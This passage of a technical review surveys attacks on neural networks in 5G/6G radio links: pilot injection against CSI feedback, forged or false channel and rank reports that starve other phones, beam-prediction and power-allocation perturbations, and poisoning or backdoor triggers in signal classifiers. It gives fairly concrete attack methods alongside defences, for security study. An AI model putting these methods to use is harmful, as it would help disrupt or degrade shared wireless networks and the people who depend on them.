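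Conventional codes have the advantage that their weakest point can be calculated. Any two codewords of the seven-bit Hamming code differ in at least three positions. To reach the point where an optimal decoder would switch to another codeword, an attacker has to move the signal halfway there, which means cancelling at least three of the seven transmitted values. This requires a perturbation with at least 3/7 of the signal's energy, a perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) of −3.7 dB. On a noiseless link, no weaker perturbation can cause an error.

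The guarantee does not hold on a noisy link. A perturbation at −6 dB can move the signal 77 per cent of the way to the boundary, and noise can move it the rest of the way, although the attacker would have to know the message to choose the right direction. The 2019 comparison didn't test this, because it used a perturbation designed for an autoencoder. As expected, that perturbation affected the Hamming code no more than noise did.

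*On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* (Lei, Jalali and colleagues, 2026) tested neural networks that decode larger, conventional error-correcting codes. These networks beat belief propagation in ordinary noise but could lose much of their performance under small directed perturbations. Perturbations computed on one neural decoder worked fairly well on others but only weakly on belief propagation. This result also does not show how belief propagation would hold up against an attack designed for it, and vanishing gradients make such an attack easy to get wrong.

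A simpler option for the small autoencoders is for the receiver to compare the received signal with each of the 16 possible signals and pick the nearest. This gives the learned code the same kind of calculable limit as the Hamming code. With 1,392 information bits, there are far too many possible signals to compare.

A neural receiver passes its output to a conventional decoder, but in tests by Saini and colleagues the decoder did not stop the attack. The LDPC decoder can correct a limited number of errors in the LLRs, but it has no other information about what was sent, so it fails when enough LLRs are confident and wrong. A base station could keep the received grid and run a conventional receiver on it whenever a block fails its checksum. This would recover the data only if the perturbation caused errors in the neural receiver but not in the conventional one, and the study did not make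 that comparison.

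## Attacks on channel reports, beam choice and power control

The most effective attack on neural receivers in the previous section put its power mainly on the pilots that a phone sends to the base station. An attacker can also target the pilots that the base station sends to the phone, or the CSI report that the phone computes from them. The base station uses this report to aim its beam, to choose how many data streams to send at once and, in some designs, to divide its power among phones. An attacker who falsifies the report can disrupt these decisions without interfering with the data signals.

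### From pilot to beam

Some networks use one frequency for both directions and alternate between the directions many times a second. The channel is then nearly the same both ways, so the base station can measure it from the phone's pilots. In frequency-division duplexing (FDD), the two directions use different frequencies, and echoes combine differently on each. If the frequencies are 190 MHz apart, two echoes whose paths differ in length by 79 cm can reinforce each other in one direction and cancel in the other. The base station therefore depends on the phone's channel report.

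Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Pilot Injection Against AI-Based CSI Feedback in FDD Massive MIMO Systems*, simulated the whole process:

1. The base station has 32 antennas and 1,024 subcarriers. Each antenna sends pilots on its own 32 subcarriers, spread across the band.
2. The phone estimates the channel from every antenna with a linear formula.
3. A neural encoder in the phone compresses the estimate into 104 numbers between −0.5 and 0.5.
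4. A quantizer rounds each number to one of four levels, which gives 208 bits.
5. The phone sends the bits, and a neural decoder at the base station rebuilds the channel from them.
6. The base station weights its antennas to match the rebuilt channel, which forms a beam towards the phone.

If $h$ is the true channel on one subcarrier and $\hat h$ the rebuilt one, the power that reaches the phone is proportional to

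$$\frac{|h^H \hat h|^2}{\|\hat h\|^2} = \text{SGCS} \cdot \|h\|^2$$

The similarity measure SGCS is the power the beam delivers as a fraction of the maximum possible. Attackers can lower it by adding a signal to the pilots, changing the encoder's input, disrupting the report in transit, or sending false reports from a phone they control.

### Disturbing the report on its way

An early simulation, *Adversarial Attack on DL-based Massive MIMO CSI Feedback* (2020), found that a white-box attack could severely damage a neural channel report. The phone in that system sent the encoder's output as analogue amplitudes, so the decoder worked on whatever values arrived.

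In 3GPP's design, the phone sends its report as bits. An error-correcting code removes the effect of weak interference, and a checksum usually detects any errors that stronger interference leaves behind, so the decoder usually gets either the phone's exact bits or no report. This probably explains why an earlier paper that Zhai and colleagues cite, Zhu and colleagues (2026), by several of the same researchers, found attacks on the link between encoder and decoder ineffective under the conditions it considered. An attacker can still jam the report, which leaves the base station with an outdated one. An attacker strong enough to drown out the phone could also send a forged report, because the checksum uses no key.

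The 2020 paper also formulated an attack on the encoder's input but tested only its attack on the analogue link. To change the input directly, an attacker would need control of the phone's software, and could then write a false report instead. An outsider can affect the input only through the signals that the phone's antenna receives.

### Injected pilots

Suppose the attacker transmits while the phone is receiving pilots, and let $a$ be the attacker's signal as it arrives, after passing through its own channel. The phone receives $y$ and computes the estimate $\hat h$:

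$$y = Bh + a + n, \qquad \hat h = \mu + K(y - B\mu)$$

Here $B$ contains the known pilots, $\mu$ is the average channel, and $K$ is a fixed matrix calculated from channel and noise statistics. Because the formula is linear, the attack adds exactly $Ka$ to the estimate, so an attacker who knows $K$ and $a$ can predict this error without knowing $h$.

The matrix $K$ lets through patterns that real channels often produce and suppresses the rest, so an attack has to resemble a plausible channel to get through. In the simulation, the noise had a tenth of the pilots' energy, but the error in the estimate had only 0.5 per cent of the channel's energy, which means $K$ removed about 95 per cent of the noise.

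The encoder then turns the contaminated estimate into bits. Suppose one of its 104 outputs should be 0.22. The quantizer rounds to the nearest of four levels, −0.375, −0.125, 0.125 and 0.375, so it picks 0.125 and the phone sends the bits 10. If the attack shifts the output to 0.27, the quantizer picks 0.375 and the phone sends 11. The base station receives 11 without error and the checksum matches, because the checksum protects only the transmitted bits, not the channel estimate they came from.

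Zhai and colleagues used a neural generator, as Bahramali and colleagues did against modulation classifiers, but with 32 transmit antennas. They trained it through all the steps from the attacker's channel to the decoder, drawing new attacker channels during training, to make the rebuilt channel as wrong as possible. The table compares it with other signals at a PSR of −4 dB, where the attacker transmits about 40 per cent as much energy as the base station puts into its pilots. The attacker's direct path to the phone carries ten times the energy of all the echoes together. The table gives errors as multiples of the channel's energy.

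| Attacker's signal | Error in the phone's estimate | Error in the rebuilt channel | SGCS | Data rate (bit/s/Hz) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.005 | 0.08 | 0.921 | 3.29 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.911 | 3.28 |
| A copy of the pilots | 0.007 | 0.08 | 0.920 | 3.29 |
| Noise aimed at the phone | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.728 | 2.99 |
| Fixed signal designed against the estimator | 3.66 | 0.66 | 0.570 | 2.66 |
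| Fixed signal designed against the whole chain | 1.95 | 1.15 | 0.480 | 2.42 |
| Generator | 1.91 | 1.21 | 0.485 | 2.43 |

The generator raised the NMSE to 0.84 dB, an error of about 1.21 times the channel's energy, compared with −10.31 dB, or about 0.09 times, for Gaussian noise. By this measure the report was less accurate than an all-zero output, which would have an error of exactly 1. However, the beam still delivered nearly half the possible power, compared with about 3 per cent for a beam in a random direction, and the data rate fell by 26 per cent.

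The comparison with Gaussian noise makes the attack look more sophisticated than it is. The attacker's antennas sent the noise in all directions, but the generator had learned to aim its signal. Aiming 32 antennas along this direct path multiplies the received power by about 29. The base station's pilots get no such gain, because each subcarrier uses a single antenna. An aimed attack that starts 4 dB below the pilots should therefore arrive about 11 dB above them.

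Noise aimed at the phone is a fairer baseline. The phone received the same energy from it as from the generator, to within 0.1 dB, and the error in the rebuilt channel was 0.36. The shape of the generator's signal therefore increases the error by a factor of 3.4, and aiming accounts for most of the remaining increase. A phone that checked the total power of the pilot symbol would probably notice interference this strong, but the study did not test a detector.

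Of the two fixed signals, the one designed against the estimator did nearly twice as much damage to the phone's estimate as the one designed against the whole chain, but only a little over half as much to the rebuilt channel. The neural encoder and decoder apparently discard much of an error that doesn't resemble the channels they trained on, so an attacker does better by taking them into account.

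The problem starts before the encoder, though. Under the generator's attack, the phone's estimate already had an error of 1.91, and the neural compression reduced it. A conventional report, for which the phone picks the closest entry from a standard table of beams, would start from the same bad estimate. Zhai and colleagues did not test one, so we can't tell from their results whether neural reports are easier to attack than the ones phones send today.

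### What the attacker has to know

The attacker in these tests has the encoder, decoder, quantizer, estimator's parameters, and pilot sequence and schedule. It also has examples of legitimate channels for training and is synchronized with the base station in time and frequency. It knows the statistics of its own channel to the phone: the average strength, the typical delays, the balance between the direct path and the echoes, and the direction and phase of the direct path.

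At the moment of attack, the attacker doesn't need to know the channel between the base station and the phone, the phone's received signal, or the current state of the echoes in its own channel. It transmits for only one pilot symbol per report, or about 70 microseconds, which is 0.2 per cent of the time if the phone reports every 40 milliseconds.

Some of these statistics are quite specific. A beam from 32 antennas is about 3 degrees wide, so the attacker has to know the phone's direction to within a degree or two. At the simulated frequency of 2 GHz, moving the phone 4 cm towards the attacker changes the phase of the direct path by about 90°. Zhai and colleagues held both the direction and the phase fixed. A wrong phase may matter less here than in an attack on a signal classifier, because the phase of the legitimate channel presumably varies between tests, so the attack has no fixed relation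 to it anyway.

Knowing the exact state of its own channel helped the attacker much more when there was no direct path. Without one, an attacker who knew only the statistics had no steady direction to aim in and caused an error of 0.14 in the rebuilt channel, while an attacker who also knew the exact state caused an error of 1.34. With a strong direct path, the same extra knowledge raised the error only from 1.21 to 1.34.

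The attacker does not need to know exactly how strong the direct path is. At a PSR of −2 dB, when the direct path was 10 dB stronger than the echoes, a generator trained for a 2 dB difference caused an error of 1.60, compared with 1.92 for a generator trained for the correct difference.

### Retraining the encoder and decoder

As a countermeasure, Zhai and colleagues left the estimator unchanged and trained the encoder and decoder on contaminated pilots. They alternated between two updates of the generator to strengthen the attack and one update of the encoder and decoder to reduce the error. Half of the training loss came from clean pilots and half from contaminated ones. Afterwards, they froze the retrained networks and trained a new generator against them.

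| Attacker's channel | PSR | Error before retraining | Error after, against a new attack | Reduction | Data rate before and after (bit/s/Hz) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong direct path (10 dB) | −4 dB | 1.21 | 0.59 | 3.15 dB | 2.43 → 2.59 |
| Strong direct path (10 dB) | 0 dB | 2.91 | 1.37 | 3.28 dB | 1.68 → 2.25 |
| Weaker direct path (4 dB) | −4 dB | 0.96 | 0.53 | 2.53 dB | 2.53 → 2.56 |
| Weaker direct path (4 dB) | 0 dB | 2.43 | 1.01 | 3.79 dB | 1.82 → 2.29 |
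| No direct path | −4 dB | 0.15 | 0.08 | 2.40 dB | 3.22 → 3.29 |
| No direct path | 0 dB | 0.22 | 0.12 | 2.65 dB | 3.14 → 3.24 |

Retraining cut the NMSE by 2.40 to 3.79 dB, which roughly halves the error, but it improved the phone's data rate less. In the first row, the attack had lowered the data rate from 3.29 to 2.43, and retraining recovered only 18 per cent of the loss. In the second row, it recovered 35 per cent.

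The test needed the new attack because the old generator would have made the defence look better than it was. Against the old generator, the retrained networks in the first row had an error of 0.44. The figures in the table are still optimistic, because each row uses a separate pair of networks trained for that attacker's type of channel and power, and an operator would have to guess both.

Two kinds of training that need less computation did not protect the networks against the attack. In a separate comparison under the conditions of the first row, networks trained for longer on clean pilots were more accurate without an attack, with an error of 0.06, but their error under attack was 1.76. Adding Gaussian noise during training lowered the error under attack only to 1.71.

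Retraining can also reduce the error while making the beam worse. With a strong direct path and a PSR of 0 dB, Zhai and colleagues compared networks trained only on attacked pilots with networks trained on an equal mixture of attacked and clean pilots. Training only on attacked pilots gave a lower error (0.85 compared with 1.35), but also a lower SGCS (0.30 compared with 0.43) and a lower data rate (1.87 compared with 2.27).

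This is probably because a decoder that can't determine the channel's direction can still reduce its squared error by shrinking its output, since an output of zero has an error of 1. Shrinking the output doesn't change its direction, which is all the beam depends on. The networks trained only on attacked pilots also did badly without an attack, with an error of 0.26 compared with 0.05 for those trained on the mixture. Choosing between the two by NMSE under attack would select the one with the worse beam.

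### Noise where the base station is silent

A much simpler attack on the phone's measurements has worked on real phones. 5G reserves some cells of the time-frequency grid in which the base station sends nothing, so that phones can measure interference there. Dino's doctoral thesis, *From Passive Sniffing to Active Signal Injection*, describes a jammer that fills only these cells with Gaussian noise. The phone measures heavy interference, so it reports a lower channel quality and a lower *rank*, the number of data streams it can receive at once. The base station then sends fewer streams, which slows the connection and, Dino notes, also makes the signal easier to intercept.

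The attacker has to find the silent cells and keep its transmissions aligned with the base station's grid. It doesn't need a model, a channel estimate or a particular phase. Its timing can be off by up to the guard interval before each OFDM symbol, and its frequency by about a hundredth of the subcarrier spacing. Dino's method located the silent cells by watching ordinary traffic, which took about 35 milliseconds on average at full load and 276 milliseconds at 20 per cent load.

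The tests used a private laboratory network with a Google Pixel 6a and a Samsung Galaxy S25. The base station, jammer and phones transmitted at low power and stood close together, so the attacker could ignore signal travel time. The tests involved no neural network, but a neural channel report would rely on the same kind of measurements. The noise can only make a channel look worse, and it does not let the attacker control where the base station points its beam.

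### A phone that lies

An attacker can also join the network as an ordinary subscriber and send false reports. This removes the difficulties with timing, phase and power, because the base station requests the report and reserves airtime for it. A neural encoder doesn't prevent this attack, because the attacker can run the encoder on any made-up channel and the decoder will reconstruct that channel.

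The idea of attacking channel reports dates from at least 2014, when Tung, Han and colleagues pointed out in *Vulnerability and Protection of Channel State Information in Multiuser MIMO Networks* that devices send these reports unencrypted. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) list the attacks that followed in *SecCSI*. In some, the attacker reads another user's data, and in others the attacker takes a larger share of the transmit power or pushes another user out of the schedule.

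Geometry explains how one phone's lie harms another phone. Suppose a base station with two antennas serves an honest phone and an attacker at the same time. To keep the two streams apart, it sends each phone's data in a direction perpendicular to the other phone's reported channel. If the angle between the honest phone's channel and the attacker's report is $\theta$, the honest phone gets

$$\sin^2 \theta$$

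of the power that a beam aimed straight at it would deliver. At 90° it loses nothing. At 10° it gets 3 per cent. So the attacker listens to the honest phone's report and sends a near copy as its own. The honest phone's data also leaks to the attacker, because the base station is now cancelling that signal in the wrong direction.

A well-designed base station wouldn't serve two phones with nearly identical channels at once, but an attacker can exploit that too. *WHACK* (Meneghello, Restuccia and Rossi) describes an earlier attack in which the attacker's channel appears nearly identical to an honest phone's, so the base station has to choose between them. If it chooses the attacker, the honest phone has to wait.

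Earlier work assumed that the attacker could see the victim's full channel, but real devices send a compressed version. Using channel measurements from commercial Wi-Fi equipment, Meneghello and colleagues found that ignoring the compression overstates the damage by up to 60 per cent. Their own attack, designed for compressed reports, still made the victim's data unreadable, with half its bits wrong, when the attacker altered less than 60 per cent of its own report. Neural encoders in 5G would compress the channel differently, so an eavesdropper would need a matching decoder, perhaps from a public reference model, to read the victim's report.

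Some lies need no information about anyone else. Barker, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *PRB Starvation at Slot Time via Rank Indicator Inflation*, simulated a phone that exaggerates its rank, claiming to support three streams when its channel supports two. Timilsina and Krunz (2025), in *Tampering Attacks on CSI Feedback Reports in 5G New Radio*, also worked on false rank reports, according to Zhai and colleagues. The lie harms other phones through a common scheduling rule, proportional fairness. In each slot, the simulated base station serves the phone with the highest score:

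$$s = \frac{r}{\bar R + 1}, \qquad \bar R \leftarrow 0.95\,\bar R + 0.05\,D$$

Here $r$ measures how fast the phone could receive now, and $D$ is the number of bits it received in that slot. A phone that has received a lot recently has a high average $\bar R$ and a low score, so other phones get a turn.

The base station uses the false rank and sends three streams. The phone can't separate them and receives nothing. Its average throughput falls towards zero, which raises its scheduling score, so the base station serves it again. In tests with four phones, the attacker got 94 to 95 per cent of the downlink slots instead of a quarter. The other phones went without service for an average of 41 to 56 milliseconds at a time. A scheduler that served the phones in turn was unaffected.

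An example shows why the honest phones wait so long. Suppose an honest phone has a channel 10 per cent better than the attacker's and receives 100,000 bits in its slot. Its average jumps to about 5,000 and then shrinks by 5 per cent per slot, while the attacker's stays near zero. The honest phone's score overtakes the attacker's only when its average has fallen below 0.1, which takes 211 slots, or about 105 milliseconds. If its channel is equal or worse, the honest phone has to wait until the attacker happens to receive a block.

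The attacker gains only disruption. The attack depends on details of the scheduler, which 3GPP leaves to manufacturers. If the scheduler's formula counted bits sent instead of bits received, the attacker's average would rise like any other device's. A base station could also reduce the number of streams after several failures in a row. In a control test with a channel and equipment limited to one stream, the false rank had no effect because the base station capped it. Barker and colleagues propose checking the reported rank against the base station's own measurements before using it.

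Liu and colleagues propose a more elaborate check on the whole report. The base station controls a panel that reflects radio waves and secretly changes its reflections between measurements. An honest phone's report should change accordingly, but an attacker doesn't know what change to fake. They tested this on software-defined radios and assumed that the attacker can't detect the panel. Under pilot injection, an honest phone's report might also fail the check, and the operator could mistake the victim for the attacker.

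### Choosing the wrong beam

A beam predictor gives every beam a score and picks the highest. Suppose beam 12 scores 4.1 and beam 13 scores 4.0. Although the scores change smoothly with the input, the base station switches abruptly to beam 13 if an attacker raises its score relative to beam 12's by a little more than 0.1.

When an attack switches a phone to a neighbouring beam, the loss of signal varies greatly with the phone's position between the beams. With 32 antennas and 32 evenly spaced beams, a phone midway between two beams gets 41 per cent of the maximum power from either, so a switch between them is easy to cause and harmless. A phone a quarter of the way from the centre of one beam to the next gets 81 per cent from the better beam and 9 per cent from its neighbour, so a switch loses nearly 10 dB. Prediction accuracy counts both switches as equal errors, so a large fall in accuracy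 can mean a small loss of signal.

*Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based mmWave Beam Prediction* (2021) describes an attack on a model that predicts which beam to use when a phone first connects to a base station at millimetre-wave frequencies. The attack greatly reduced the model's accuracy. It could also make the model select the worst beam, which is a more telling test.

Other early studies measured the error in the network's numerical output instead. *Adversarial Machine Learning Security Problems for 6G* (2021) and the closely related *Security Concerns on Machine Learning Solutions for 6G Networks* (2021) both applied the one-step sign method to simulated channels from a public dataset. The first describes its setting as a street crossing and changed each input by 0.01 to 0.1. The undefended predictor was vulnerable, and training on attacked inputs protected it against the same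 method. Kuzlu, Catak and colleagues (2022), in *The Adversarial Security Mitigations of mmWave Beamforming Prediction Models*, added defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the graded outputs of the first, and reported that both defences were effective. As the tests of neural receivers showed, resistance to a one-step attack is weak evidence of resistance to a stronger one.

The sign method also assumes that the attacker can raise some inputs and lower others. When the inputs are signal strengths, raising them over the air is much easier than lowering them. An attacker can make a weak beam look stronger by transmitting while the phone measures it, without knowing the phase. To make a strong beam look weaker, the attacker would have to cancel the base station's signal, which requires exact control of phase and amplitude.

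The base station can limit the damage by trying the predictor's top few beams and keeping the one the phone receives best. The attacker then has to push every good beam out of those top few, or interfere with the trial as well.

Beam predictors can also use information about the surroundings. Chen and colleagues describe an attack on such predictors that uses the relationship between a user's location and the beam serving that user. The attacker computes a universal perturbation without access to the model or the correct beams. A defence that refines the model's internal features improved accuracy under attack by up to 37 per cent. Chen and colleagues do not say whether the inputs were camera images.

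If the base station predicts beams from a camera, a radio transmitter can't alter the input, but someone who changes what the camera sees might. Suppose the image is 1,280 pixels wide and covers 90 degrees. A beam 3.6 degrees wide then corresponds to about 50 pixels, so an attack that makes the network misplace the phone by that much shifts the beam by one position. The attacker wouldn't need to control the phase or timing of a radio signal. However, if the phone measures a weak signal on the predicted beam, the base station can detect that something is wrong and return to an ordinary search.

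### Power settings that break the rules

A base station with many antennas also has to divide its transmit power among phones. Conventional optimization can do this within the power limit, but it can be slow. A neural network can learn to imitate the results, usually without a guarantee that the total power stays within the limit. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Power Allocation* (2021) and *Downlink Power Allocation in Massive MIMO via Deep Learning* (2022) examine attacks on such networks.

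If $S(x)$ is the total power that the network assigns for input $x$, a small change $\delta$ in the input gives

$$S(x + \delta) \approx S(x) + \delta \cdot \nabla S(x)$$

Good allocations often use nearly all the available power, so a small increase can push the total over the limit. Suppose a base station can transmit at most 20 watts and the neural network assigns 1.98 watts to each of ten phones, or 19.8 watts in total. If an attacker changes the input so that each output rises by 2 per cent, the total becomes 20.2 watts and the allocation is *infeasible*, meaning that it requires more power than the base station can transmit.

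The base station can easily repair this failure by multiplying every value by 20/20.2, which reduces each phone's power by about 1 per cent. An attack that keeps the total within the limit is harder to catch. If it takes 1.5 watts from one phone and spreads them over the other nine, the sum stays at 19.8 watts, but the first phone keeps only about a quarter of its power.

An outside attacker can't edit the neural network's input directly and has to corrupt the measurements used to produce it. A compromised phone can attack more easily by falsifying its own channel report. The most effective false report depends on how the base station divides power among phones. In power-domain non-orthogonal multiple access (NOMA), two phones share a frequency at the same time, and the phone with the weaker channel gets more power. A phone that understates its channel quality can therefore get more power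 than it should.

*False-CSI Attacks in Power-Domain NOMA for 6G* (2026) notes that overstating the channel usually hurts the attacker, because a weak phone that claims to be stronger gets less power and a lower data rate. Overstating makes more sense for an attacker who wants to influence decisions based on ranking, such as which phones the base station serves, which it pairs together and where it points its beams. The paper distinguishes false reports that leave the order of the two phones unchanged, create a tie or reverse the order. A reversal matters most in NOMA, because the stronger phone normally decodes the weaker phone's signal first and subtracts it to recover its own. If the base station has the order wrong, it gives that task to the phone with the worse channel.

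## Corrupted training data and hidden triggers

A phone that misreports its channel can distort the base station's decisions only while it sends false reports. If the base station also stores those reports and later trains a neural network on them, they affect other phones too, and the effect continues after the first phone disconnects.

### Where the training data comes from

Release 19 relies on *offline training*, which 3GPP's *Introduction of AI/ML for NR Air interface feature in TS38.300* (2025) defines as training on a dataset collected beforehand. 3GPP's *38.300 v19.3.0* limits network-side collection to beam management. The base station or the operator's management system starts the collection, and the phone logs signal measurements in its memory, periodically or when a set event occurs. The phone can announce that it has data when the log reaches a set size, and it stops measuring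 when the memory is full. It sends the log to the base station in a Radio Resource Control (RRC) message, the type used to control the connection.

Messages that carry logged training data have integrity protection once security is active, unlike live CSI and beam reports. But a dishonest phone can log false values, and a nearby transmitter can distort what an honest phone measures.

Phones can collect data for their own beam management and CSI prediction models. Under 3GPP's rules, the base station decides whether a phone may ask to do this and when it must stop. According to 3GPP, the work item's objectives exclude collecting this data through the core network, the management system or an application server. Phone and chip makers therefore have to arrange their own way of getting the data from phones to a training server. 3GPP added a separate collection procedure for positioning models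 in the base station.

A training example also needs a correct answer, called the label. Kontes, Michalopoulos and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position Paper* that phones and the network often depend on each other for complete examples. A base station controls which beams it sends but needs phones to measure them, and a positioning model in a phone needs the phone's true position from the network.

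| Model | Who measures | Source of the label | Who could falsify the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam predictor in the base station | Phone | The phone's measurements of the beams to be predicted | The phone, or a transmitter near it |
| CSI predictor in the phone | Phone | A later measurement by the same phone | A transmitter near the phone, malicious software on it, or an intruder on the training server |
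| Positioning model in the phone | Phone | The phone's true position, from the network | The same, or anyone who can alter the network's position data |
| CSI encoder and decoder | Phone, or a simulator | The channel description that the decoder should rebuild | The same, or the company that supplies the data |

The beam predictor in the base station is especially exposed because the phone supplies both the input and the label. A malicious phone can fabricate a matching pair, which would pass a consistency check. Kontes and colleagues see a similar weakness in monitoring that relies on the phone's own scores.

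For CSI compression, the three Release 20 options expose companies to different risks. A company that receives a dataset trains its own half of the model and can inspect the data, although false examples may be hard to spot. A phone maker that receives encoder weights runs a neural network that someone else trained. Many companies could examine a public reference model, but a flaw in it would reach every product that copies it. A network vendor has little reason to sabotage reports that its own base stations need, so an intruder in the vendor's training system is probably the greater danger. In February 2026, 3GPP still listed all three options as subject to feedback from other working groups.

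### Three aims of poisoning

Suppose that a fraction $\rho$ of the training examples is false. Training then minimizes

$$L = (1-\rho)\,L_{\text{clean}} + \rho\,L_{\text{poison}}$$

In untargeted poisoning, the false examples look like ordinary ones but have wrong labels. The network can't fit both the false and the ordinary examples, so its overall accuracy falls. This is the easiest kind of poisoning to notice, because accuracy also falls on a trusted test set.

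Targeted poisoning concentrates the false examples on inputs the attacker cares about. *Security and Privacy of 6G Federated Learning-enabled Dynamic Spectrum Sharing* (Vo, Dayaratne and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an attacker who makes one radio channel look busy to keep others off it. An attacker can also make a busy channel look free, so that other devices transmit on it and interfere with each other. An accuracy test detects the poisoning only if it includes enough examples from the targeted channel.

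To create a backdoor, the attacker adds a trigger to the false training examples. The trigger distinguishes them from ordinary inputs, so a large enough network can learn both the normal task from the clean examples and the attacker's rule from the false ones. The attacker then has to produce the trigger each time they use the backdoor, whereas a targeted attack works on inputs that occur naturally.

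### Transmitting while a sensor gathers data

A radio attacker can poison a dataset without having access to it. Sagduyu, Shi and Erpek (2019), in *Adversarial Deep Learning for Over-the-Air Spectrum Poisoning Attacks*, simulated a transmitter that shares a channel with background traffic. The transmitter measures the received power at the start of each time slot. A small neural network uses the ten latest readings to predict whether the slot is free, and the transmitter sends data if the network predicts that it is. The receiver acknowledges each successful transmission. Without an attack, the transmitter successfully used 95 of 96 free slots.

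The attacker proceeds in four steps:

1. It measures the power at its own location and notes which slots end with an acknowledgement, whose content it doesn't need to decode.
2. It trains its own neural network to predict these successes. In the test, this network missed 4 of 95.
3. It looks for moments when its predictions suddenly get worse, which suggests that the victim has retrained, and works out the schedule from them.
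4. While the victim gathers new training data, the attacker transmits during the short sensing period of each slot that it expects to be successful.

The victim's labels record whether the background transmitter was actually on. The poisoned examples therefore pair a high power reading with the label "free", so the network presumably learns that a channel can be free even when the power reading is high. After retraining, the victim transmitted in 31.6 per cent of slots, up from 19.6 per cent, but only 61 per cent of its transmissions succeeded, down from 97 per cent.

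Throughput fell from 98.96 to 87.27 per cent, but the second figure overstates the victim's performance because it divides all successes by the number of free slots, and eight of those successes happened in busy slots. The victim used 88 of 110 free slots, or 80 per cent. It also transmitted in 69 slots that the background transmitter was using.

The same short transmissions do far more damage in an evasion attack, where they mislead the victim's live decisions. They cut throughput to 3.13 per cent, compared with 41.67 per cent for ordinary jamming with the same energy. Poisoning does less harm, but the damage continues after the attacker stops. Sagduyu and colleagues also report that poisoning followed by evasion lowered throughput further, to 2.72 per cent. The further drop is probably not a real effect, because both figures represent only three successes, in 96 free slots for evasion alone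 and 110 for the combined attack.

Unlike the adversarial perturbations in earlier sections, this attack needs no gradient and no control of phase, because the victim measures only power. The simulated distances and transmit powers imply that the attacker's signal reaches the victim, on average, half as strong as the background traffic. The attacker's timing can also be somewhat imprecise, since the sensing period is a tenth of the slot. These features make the attack more plausible outside simulation than most.

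The labels are its weak point. A real transmitter needs some way to tell whether a slot was free, and if it relies on the same power readings, it will label the attacker's signal "busy". It would then learn that high power means a busy channel, which is normally true.

The paper's defence poisons the attacker's own training data. The victim deliberately makes some wrong decisions, which corrupts the acknowledgements that the attacker learns from. This raised throughput under the evasion attack from 3.13 to 76.04 per cent.

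In this literature, "poisoning" does not always mean corrupting training data. *Spectrum Data Poisoning with Adversarial Deep Learning* (Shi, Erpek and Sagduyu, 2019) uses the word for interference that falsifies the input to a live decision without changing the training data.

### Planting a backdoor in a signal classifier

Davaslioglu and Sagduyu (2019), in *Trojan Attacks on Wireless Signal Classification with Adversarial Machine Learning*, published what later researchers describe as the first backdoor attack on radio communications. They tested it on a classifier that distinguishes simulated 16-QAM signals from 8PSK, a modulation with eight points on a circle. The attacker takes some 16-QAM examples from the training set, rotates every I/Q sample in them by the same angle, relabels them as 8PSK and puts them back. To use the backdoor, the attacker transmits 16-QAM signals with that rotation.

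When the attacker poisoned 10 per cent of the training examples, the classifier labelled more than 90 per cent of the rotated signals as 8PSK. Its accuracy on clean signals stayed very close to normal even with four times as many poisoned examples. The attacker needs access to the data but not to the model. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu suggest that someone could also plant the backdoor through a pretrained model or while manufacturing the hardware that runs the classifier.

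Randomly rotating the training and test signals, which was meant to remove the trigger's effect, made the classifier much less accurate on clean signals. The classifier apparently relied on a signal's absolute phase, as in the sensing example with the 36° trigger. A better defence was to examine the values in the classifier's last hidden layer. Grouping these values into clusters revealed the poisoning even when only a few examples carried the trigger, while a simpler statistical test for outliers did not.

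Salmi and Bogucka (2026), in *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-based Modulation Classification*, use a hardware fault as the trigger. A power amplifier can't reproduce amplitudes above a certain threshold, so it clips them. OFDM signals have many peaks because their subcarriers sometimes add up. The attacker finds samples up to 10 per cent below the threshold and raises them just above it before they enter the amplifier. The amplifier then clips them, and the resulting distortion spreads over all the subcarriers and looks like ordinary hardware wear.

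In simulations with 11 modulation types, poisoning 5 per cent of the OFDM symbols gave a success rate of about 95 per cent at an SNR of 8 dB. The 2019 rotation needed 12 per cent to do as well. Accuracy on clean signals stayed within about 2 per cent of normal. Salmi and Bogucka then tried three defences:

| Defence | What it looks for | Result | Sign of a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | A label that an unusually small added pattern can force | Anomaly index 0.92 to 1.13 | Above 2 |
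| STRIP | Inputs whose label stays the same when disturbed at random | Average entropy 1.81 with the trigger, 1.83 without | Much lower entropy with the trigger |
| Activation clustering | Separate groups of values in the last layer | Silhouette score about 0.07 | Above 0.4 |

Clustering had detected the rotation trigger, so the amplifier's distortion may be stealthier, but the two tests also differed. Clustering normally compares training examples that share a label, which makes a relabelled signal stand out from the genuine ones. Salmi and Bogucka describe applying it instead to clean and triggered test signals, where the differences between modulation types could hide the trigger.

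The attack is also less physical than its name suggests, because the attacker distorts the signals before transmission but still needs access to the dataset to change their labels. To set off the backdoor on someone else's signal, the attacker trains a neural network to imitate the amplifier, predicts the distortion and transmits it at the same time as the signal. The simulation adds this distortion directly to the signal, which Salmi and Bogucka justify by citing the 2019 finding that fading doesn't affect the trigger. But that trigger was part of the attacker's own signal and passed through the same channel, whereas a trigger from a separate transmitter has its own channel.

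The results at low SNR are harder to believe. Salmi and Bogucka report a success rate above 92 per cent even at −8 dB, where the noise has about six times the signal's power. The threshold is 3 dB above the signal's average power, so even if the attacker raised every sample by a tenth of the threshold, the change would have only 2 per cent of the signal's power. A classifier seems unlikely to recognize that change under noise with 300 times its power. It might instead give the target label to most very noisy signals, with or without the trigger. The study's three measures (success with the trigger, and clean accuracy with and without the backdoor) don't rule this out.

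### One false update among ten

Federated learning leaves the data on the devices. As Ferrag, Friha and colleagues describe in *Edge Learning for 6G-enabled Internet of Things* (2023), each device trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the changes to a server, which combines them into a new model and repeats the process. The Release 19 text describes collecting data instead, so attacks on federated training currently apply to research systems.

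The simplest way to combine updates is to average them. Take a single weight and ten devices. Nine send +1, meaning that the weight should rise by one step, and a malicious device sends −9:

$$\text{mean} = \frac{9 \times 1 + (-9)}{10} = 0, \qquad \text{median} = +1$$

With the mean, one device has stopped the weight from changing. It could also have set the result to any value $m$ by sending $10m - 9$. The median does not depend on how extreme the false value is, so the attacker gains nothing by exaggerating it.

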